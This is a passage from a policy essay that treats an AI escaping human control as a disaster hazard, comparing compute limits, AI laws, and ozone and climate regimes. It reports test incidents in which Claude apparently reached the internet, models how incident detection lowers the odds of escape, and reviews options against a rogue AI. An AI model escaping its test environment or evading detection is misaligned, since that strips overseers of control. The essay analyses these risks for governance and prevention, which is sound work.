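The statement does not explain how to enforce a ban or where superintelligence begins. Biologists face a similar problem in deciding which steps towards mirror bacteria to forbid, but the economic stakes are far higher for AI. The American grants for mirror cells came to a few million dollars, while Anthropic alone has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

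### Limits on computing power

Officials can't see intelligence, but they can count chips. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a standard language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

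An H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 of them and tens of megawatts of electricity. Eight H100s would take around a thousand years, which shows how strict the threshold in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty is.

Advanced chips are also a chokepoint. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit how many organizations can build the largest clusters. She also thinks features built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement, though they need much more technical work.

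But a fixed limit on chips weakens as methods improve. If the number of chips needed for a given result halved every year, a job that needs 32,000 chips now would need 1,000 after five years and about eight after twelve. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop research into efficiency. A permanent ban could gradually come to need the kind of policing that Bostrom described, whereas a ban of a few years could concentrate on large data centres.

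Companies can also improve a model after its main training, or let it work longer on each problem. A rule that counts only the main training would miss some of the resulting gain in ability.

### What existing laws require

The European Union and California already use the computing power needed to train a model to decide which developers need closer oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

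California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

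Laws in the EU and California require AI companies to examine the hazards they produce and answer for them. This goes further than most disaster policy, but the laws don't forbid a company to build a more capable system.

European law applies mainly once a developer puts a model on the market. According to Anthropic's risk report, its models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. The danger could therefore arise before the law has much effect. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

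Voluntary commitments have proved unreliable. Anthropic promised to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance of safety, but later dropped that promise. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints reproduced by Mowshowitz, adds that the company's separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility and lists costly steps the company has taken for safety, including strong biological safeguards. A company can take such steps sincerely and still be unwilling to stop while its rivals continue.

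### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a way round this problem in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability. Constantin explains that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

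Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, it is:

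perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is useful because it doesn't depend on any particular exam, on which models may soon get full marks.

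Perplexity is also a flawed measure, because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers could probably manipulate it. A limit on perplexity might push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

The shift to reinforcement learning seems the most damaging of these problems. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable in the ways that matter for loss of control without changing its perplexity score. Perplexity might work as one measure among several, alongside tests of what agents can do and a count of the total computing power used in training.

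The proposal also doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be. Constantin reports that OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is a good reason to want shared rules, but the same competitive pressure would tempt companies to cheat. Still, the proposal matters because the people who produce the hazard are asking for limits on it, which NAM and its owners never did in Groningen.

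### Reducing vulnerability to AI systems

If prevention at the source fails, people first have to notice, and Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how hard that can be. The company began with about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, another set of records, which it had overlooked, turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records, but found nothing else as serious. The thoroughness is encouraging, but seven months is a long delay, and a reviewer from the same model family might share the faults it is looking for.

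Detection can make escape much less likely, but it protects less well against more capable systems. Suppose a system has 50 independent ways to escape, each with a 1% chance of success. If it can try them all unnoticed, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If people have a 50% chance of noticing each failed attempt and shutting the system down for good, the chance of escape drops to about 2%. But if a more capable system has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of escaping is about 46% with the same detection, because it often succeeds before anyone notices a failed attempt.

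Governments have begun to treat AI escaping human control as a matter for disaster management. In September 2026 METR's president testified at a hearing on rogue AI before the US Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) urged policymakers to rely on facts about how AI systems have behaved. An emergency plan would have to settle who can order a data centre to shut down, how its operators would confirm the order, and how officials would communicate if they no longer trusted their own networks. Countries would also need to agree in advance to help one another, since copies of a system could be running in several of them.

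The options are much worse once a system has spread widely. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) of the research organization RAND considered shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialized software to hunt the system down. None is an easy solution, and the first two would themselves do enormous damage.

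Society can also become less dependent on AI. Hospitals, water companies and power grids could keep manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Organizations could use models from different developers so that one fault would not disable all their systems at once, although models trained in similar ways may share faults.

| Measure | Against a weak system | Against a system more capable than its opponents |
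|---|---|---|
| Incident detection | People can often correct it before it does much harm | Useful mainly early on, before the system reaches that level |
| Emergency shutdown | Works if operators know where it is running | Works only if it comes before the system spreads |
| Infrastructure that runs without AI | Keeps essential services going | May slow the system down, but does not restore control |
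| Models from several developers | Keeps a failure from spreading everywhere | Helps only if the other models stay reliable and are strong enough |

These measures are worth having because people now use weaker systems, and most of the measures also help with cyberattacks and ordinary breakdowns. But they offer little protection against superintelligence. Their main value against it may be that detecting a small failure early could persuade governments to stop a company from building something worse.

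### Why sceptics prefer resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the most feared scenario would happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that a capable system gets power only if people give it some, and that businesses will not hand important decisions to AI that has not proved reliable in less important ones. They expect the handover to take decades. In the meantime, they think audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which engineers already use for other dangerous machines, can keep AI under control.

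They also worry that restrictions strict enough to prevent superintelligence would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Fewer people would then be able to study its faults or compete with its owners, so society might become more fragile.

Their point about gradual adoption is somewhat persuasive for hospitals and banks, which answer to regulators and customers, but less so for AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks, according to a list that Mowshowitz reproduces. The company is giving its models a large part in building their successors while METR is unconvinced by the evidence that the models are aligned. An escape would most likely begin at such a company, regardless of how quickly other organizations adopt AI.

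The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. An authority that could inspect every large data centre and decide who may use it would have great influence over the economy. Rules that covered only the very largest systems, or that expired on a set date, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

Other researchers expect people to lose control slowly, without any AI escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Each step may seem sensible, because a company that keeps human managers could lose business to one that does not. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if every AI system had done what its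 owner asked.

Gas revenue led the Dutch state to neglect the residents of Groningen for decades. A government that got most of its income from AI companies might neglect its citizens in the same way. Groningers, however, could still vote, sue and testify, and they eventually won.

If control erodes in this way, vulnerability matters more than the ability of any one model, as Liu, Lauta and Maas would expect. Useful protections would include laws that reserve certain decisions for people, taxes that spread the income from AI, and courts and elections that do not depend on AI. A limit on capability would slow the process but would not stop companies from replacing people with the AI they already have.

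The two fears are compatible but call for different measures. Resilience and legal protections are the right main response to gradual erosion, but they would do very little against a sudden escape by a superintelligent system. The sceptics' case for relying on them therefore depends on such an escape being very unlikely, which is hard to assume with confidence after the incidents of 2026 and METR's reviews.

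### The five questions for loss of control

A handful of companies produce the most capable AI systems, using chips and data centres that governments can find. To stop the hazard at its source, the countries that host them would have to act together. This will become harder as costs fall and the number of possible developers grows.

A general halt would sacrifice a great deal, including medical research and better defences against hackers. A ban on superintelligence alone would preserve most of what people use today, if officials could define superintelligence.

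People can protect themselves fairly well against weak AI systems, but no known measure would reliably protect them against one much more capable than humans.

A capable system could search defences for gaps and perhaps find them faster than people could close them. Companies might also take more risks if they trusted their safeguards too much.

Society recovered easily from the incidents of 2026. It might never recover from losing control of a superintelligent system, so developers should not build one until they can show that people could still correct it and shut it down.

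## Which institutions could act at the source

Bans on mirror bacteria and the riskiest experiments with viruses would need someone to enforce them, as would a rule that developers must not build superintelligence until they can show that people could still correct it. Most countries already have a disaster agency that deals with many kinds of hazard, but it usually has little power over companies and laboratories. Regulators have that power, but each tends to know only one industry.

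The responses to ozone depletion and climate change are useful precedents for dividing this work. Governments protected the ozone layer with a treaty aimed almost entirely at the source. For climate change, they negotiate over emissions under one agreement and over disaster losses largely under another.

### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1987, while governments were negotiating a treaty, the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could rely on hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Critics pointed out that these would not protect fish or crops.

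Governments chose to stop ozone depletion at its source rather than only reduce people's vulnerability to it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments required a complete phase-out. Countries have now eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty bans. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

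The Montreal Protocol has its own secretariat and expert panels, and a fund that helps poorer countries pay to phase out the chemicals it bans. It also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gave reluctant governments a reason to sign. Disaster agencies had little to contribute, since the work depended on knowing how to make refrigerators without CFCs.

Ozone depletion was a favourable case for action at the source because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes were within reach. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but promised in 1988 to stop making them. Violations can also be detected by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions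 soon fell again.

The Montreal Protocol could survive that episode because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. If a hundredth of CFC production continues illegally, so does roughly a hundredth of the harm. But if one AI developer in a hundred builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of the other ninety-nine may do nothing to limit the harm. A single release of mirror bacteria could be just as hard to undo. A treaty on either hazard would need much better compliance than the Montreal Protocol has had.

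### Separate systems for emissions and losses

The Sendai Framework, adopted at a United Nations conference in 2015, calls climate change a driver of disaster risk. But under paragraph 13, governments should respect the mandate of the UN climate convention when they address it, and a footnote places the framework's climate issues within that mandate. Disaster officials can therefore plan for worse floods, but they have no role in setting limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

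This division had practical advantages. Governments could agree on disaster policy in the Sendai Framework in March 2015 without reopening their dispute over emissions, which they took up in Paris that December. The Paris Agreement is a legally binding treaty, unlike the voluntary Sendai Framework, but it lets countries set their own emission targets. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C expected before the agreement. Disaster agencies could hardly have negotiated those pledges, although it is debatable how much of the improvement the agreement caused, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper.

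People whose losses neither disaster agencies nor the climate convention had prevented got much less help. Disaster agencies could count ruined houses but could not make anyone pay for them, and wealthy countries resisted paying compensation under the convention. Governments agreed to create a fund for such losses only in 2022, thirty years after adopting the convention, and the first pledges came to well under a billion dollars. NAM, by contrast, had a legal duty to pay for the damage it caused in Groningen, though it paid grudgingly.

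*Climate change and the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2015) criticizes the framework's cautious wording on work across sectors, which it says entrenches "artificial differences and divisions". It also criticizes the framework for putting too much emphasis on climate change as a single cause of disasters. The division between climate and disaster policy is artificial in at least one respect, because the climate convention also covers adaptation. A government planning a sea wall may have to fit it into separate climate and disaster strategies.

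The two sides have since moved closer. In 2023 governments chose UNDRR as one of two hosts for a network that gives poorer countries technical help with climate losses. A separate regime can clearly work to prevent hazards at their source, but somebody has to decide early who will help the people it fails to protect.

### Hazards missing from the UN list

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, maintain a standard list of hazards. Governments use it to name hazards consistently when they record losses and assess risks. In the Maldives, officials matched local terms to the list, reviewed which hazards concerned them most and used the results in the country's disaster strategy for 2024 to 2030. Planners who start from the list may overlook a hazard that isn't on it.

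Experts first compiled the list of hazards in 2019 and 2020. To limit it, they included only hazards that could affect a community, had measurable components in space and time, and had "proactive and reactive measures" available, according to UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025).

The last test makes sense for a planner, who has no use for an entry that nobody can act on, but it requires measures for both before and after a hazard arrives. A hazard that people could do nothing about once it arrived would fail the test, even though it gives them the best reason to act beforehand. Replacing "and" with "or" would solve the problem.

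The number of real hazards the test excludes depends on how strictly the experts apply it. Mirror bacteria might pass because a few antibiotics should work against them. Even an escaped superintelligence might technically pass, since governments could try shutting down the internet. The test of space and time could be harder to meet. An earthquake has an epicentre and a date, but if people lost control to AI gradually, as Kulveit and Douglas fear, nobody could say exactly where or when it happened.

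PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) contains the final list of 281 entries, one fewer than the draft. None is for AI. The 50 technological hazards include malware, cyberbullying and road accidents.

| Case | Closest entries on the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes from gas extraction | Earthquake; Safety Hazards Associated with Oil and Gas |
| Laboratory and engineered pathogens | Individual diseases such as Smallpox; Biological Agents |
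| Mirror bacteria | None that names them; Biological Agents if used as a weapon |
| AI that finds software flaws | Malware; Supply Chain Attack; other cyber hazards |
| AI that escapes human control | None |

AI may be absent for a reason other than the third test. The original experts also left out complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few hazards, and underlying drivers such as climate change. AI could reasonably belong to either group. Malware does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, so a separate entry for AI-written malware would add little. This does not justify leaving out loss of control, where the AI system is itself the hazard.

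The 2025 revision also shows that disaster specialists tend to classify hazards by their effects rather than their causes. The earlier list had a separate entry for shaking caused by human activity, including work in gas fields, reservoirs and mines. The revision merged it into "Earthquake" and moved the causes into the description. UNDRR and the International Science Council justify a similar merger of several tsunami entries on the grounds that, for the user, a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever set it off. The cause of an earthquake also makes no difference to a builder in Groningen, because a wall needs the same strength either way, but it matters to a regulator, who can order a company to stop work that causes earthquakes but cannot stop natural ones.

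AI could be added fairly easily later because the new numbering system in UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) leaves room for more hazards within each group. The experts also recommended that future reviews look harder for emerging hazards. An entry would help governments discuss loss of control in national risk assessments, but it would not give anyone authority over an AI company.

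### What UNDRR published in 2023

UNDRR had known about the gap for two years. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the agency, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which of the 302 hazards then on the list could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They consulted experts and used 254 survey responses to calculate the share of respondents who thought each hazard could escalate. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict said it could, while respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods.

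Ten hazards had the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also named two dangers missing from the list, climate change and AI. The note suggests they were missing because they combine many hazards or are still emerging.

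The ten hazards were chosen by how strongly respondents agreed that they could escalate, which doesn't measure how likely they are, so the list is not a ranking of the worst dangers. A hazard that 26 people assessed could score higher than one that a hundred people disagreed about. The ten include nuclear winter and also algal blooms, which can poison seafood and kill fish over large areas but are a much smaller danger. Asteroid impacts were on the original list but did not make the ten. The survey is better evidence that specialists recruited through UNDRR's own networks already saw AI as part of their subject.

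The 2025 revision added no entry for AI and left out the two dangers that survey respondents had found missing. When it reorganized the cyber hazards, it also broke up the entry for internet-connected devices, one of the ten hazards that the survey had singled out, though the new entries on cyberattacks may well be more useful to planners.

UNDRR's companion study on biotechnology and AI, *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework and warns that risk governance is struggling to keep up with technology. It also suggests that the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits. That claim is too sweeping, since new biotechnology also produced the COVID-19 vaccines. Stauffer, the first author of both publications, draws on the study to call for "risk-informed development", in which societies consider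 possible disasters when choosing what to build and invest in. This comes close to prevention at the source but doesn't specify who should refuse permission.

In the briefing note, Stauffer and colleagues say that risks on this scale probably belong with central parts of government. They are more definite that these risks should not become an extra task for emergency and disaster authorities. This position is striking in a UNDRR publication, because an agency seldom argues that a growing subject belongs mainly to someone else. Stauffer and colleagues also recommend that the bodies responsible analyse and plan for these risks together.

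### An American disaster agency assesses AI

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence law. The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to hurricanes and floods, to assess the risks of global catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review commissioned by UNDRR and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote the act's examples, which include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. They note that it is unclear how Congress chose these examples.

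RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. The assessment covered AI as a hazard in its own right. RAND concluded that the overall risk of global catastrophe had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It warned that AI could worsen other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war, could destabilize governments and infrastructure, and might leave people without power over their own future.

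RAND's main recommendations applied to both AI and pandemics. They called for the government to assess these risks more thoroughly, coordinate and expand research on them, and work more closely with other countries. They also called for officials to draw up plans and strategies where the evidence was good enough. When research could not remove the uncertainty, officials should choose plans that would still work if their expectations proved wrong.

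This was sensible advice, but FEMA could not have done much to stop these hazards at their source even if the report had recommended it, because the agency does not license laboratories or approve AI models. Congress had added new hazards to a system built to reduce vulnerability, and the act calls for the kind of planning FEMA already does, including a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

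Since then, the government has acted at the source mainly through other channels. The White House and the agencies that fund research restricted dangerous experiments and set rules for buying synthetic DNA, and in June 2026 the government briefly forced Anthropic to disable two models. None of these steps appears to have resulted from the RAND assessment. But the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management held its hearing on rogue AI in September 2026, so the legislators who oversee disaster policy have at least considered the subject.

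Another weakness is that the act requires a new report only every ten years after the first. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but it is far too slow for AI, where a few months can make a large difference. RAND finished its work before AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests, and the next assessment is not due until the 2030s.

### Widening the disaster mandate

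Governments could give disaster bodies explicit responsibility for preventing man-made hazards at their source. These bodies already compare very different hazards and know how a failure in one system can spread to others. California's emergency office already receives reports of serious AI incidents. The Sendai Framework's scope includes man-made hazards, so governments could build on it. They could also change the qualifying clause in its goal when they negotiate a successor for the years after 2030.

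A single body responsible for both approaches could also compare them directly. In Groningen, one agency with authority over both gas production and house strengthening might have noticed in 2018 that ending production was no reason to pause the strengthening.

To stop hazards at their source, UNDRR would have to become a very different organization. Under paragraph 48 of the Sendai Framework, its tasks are to review progress, publish guidance, promote good practice, support national plans and convene meetings. It has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. The framework also gives each state primary responsibility for its own risks, which suits floods better than a hazard that a company in another country produces.

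National disaster agencies have more authority, but they focus on frequent events. Suppose a country has a 20% chance each year of a flood that kills 50 people, and a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million. The flood is 200 times as likely, but the pandemic causes 100 times as many deaths on average (1,000 a year compared with 10). An agency that ranks hazards by frequency will prepare for the flood, and voters will probably encourage this because they will remember the last flood.

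Extreme natural hazards are neglected too, even though they clearly belong to the disaster field. Stauffer and colleagues estimate a one in six chance per century of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more. Such an eruption could cool the planet for years and disrupt the food supply of one to three billion people, yet they found no global fund dedicated to preparing for it. An office that struggles to find money for volcanoes is unlikely to do better with AI. In a small, poor country, the added work could also take staff away from preparing for yearly storms, and the office would still have no influence over the AI companies.

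### Keeping separate regulators

The alternative is to leave each hazard to a specialist body with legal powers. This is how the Montreal Protocol succeeded, and most existing controls on the other hazards work the same way. Research funders can cut off a laboratory's money, and the European Commission can fine an AI developer. A regulator that deals with one industry for years also learns where the industry's chokepoints are and how companies try to get round the rules.

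But specialists can become too close to the industry they oversee, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs did with NAM. A disaster agency with no stake in the gas revenue might have asked harder questions.

Some hazards have no clear regulator. If an AI model helps someone design a virus, an AI office may regard the threat as a biological problem, while a health agency may know nothing about the model until people fall ill. Regulators also have little reason to prepare for their own failure. The body that bans mirror bacteria would not normally stockpile antibiotics against them, and doing so might look like an admission that the ban won't work.

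A new regulator for every hazard would be expensive. Governments also usually create a regulator only after they have recognized the danger, so no regulator would be looking for hazards that haven't been recognized yet.

### Sharing the assessment and dividing the powers

In a third arrangement, disaster bodies and regulators would assess hazards together but keep their separate powers. Disaster specialists would estimate how much harm a hazard could do and how far protection could reduce that harm. Regulators would work out who could stop the hazard and at what cost. If they found that protection could achieve very little, the regulator would have a documented reason to impose stricter limits. If they found that the source was already beyond control, more of the money could go to defences.

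A body above both, such as a prime minister's office or a cabinet committee, should decide how to divide that money. This is close to what Stauffer and colleagues recommend. It would also let a disaster agency warn about AI without having to hire people who can inspect a data centre.

The danger is that institutions keep assessing a hazard without acting to stop it. That happened in Groningen, where the minister responded to the mining regulator's 2013 warning with more studies. Another joint report would have changed little, because the regulator had already reached the right conclusion but lacked the power to impose it.

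The assessors could also have a narrow range of views. Sundaram and Mani searched the academic literature on existential and global catastrophic risk and found that nearly two thirds of it came from authors in the United States and Britain, and about 1% from Africa. Their search was crude and covered only publications in English. But an international assessment that relied on this field would mostly reflect the views of researchers in two rich countries, one of them home to several leading AI companies.

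Companies also hold much of the evidence, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic. An assessment body would need a legal right to that evidence, including for models that a company uses only internally.

Sharing the assessment still seems the best of the three arrangements, provided the assessment has consequences. The law could require the regulator to respond publicly within, say, 90 days, either by acting or by explaining why it had not. For AI, a new assessment should follow each large advance in capability, regardless of schedule. The regulator also needs emergency powers that do not depend on the joint assessment, because a developer could finish training a dangerous model while the two agencies were still agreeing on a draft.

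Countries would need a similar arrangement among themselves. UNDRR could convene the assessment, as it already does for the hazard list, but limits on AI would need an agreement among the countries that host the developers and make the chips. A short, separate treaty could cover mirror bacteria, and WHO's Pandemic Agreement already contains general duties on laboratory safety. Any new treaty should state from the start who pays for protection and repair if the controls fail, because climate negotiators took thirty years to agree on even a small fund for this.
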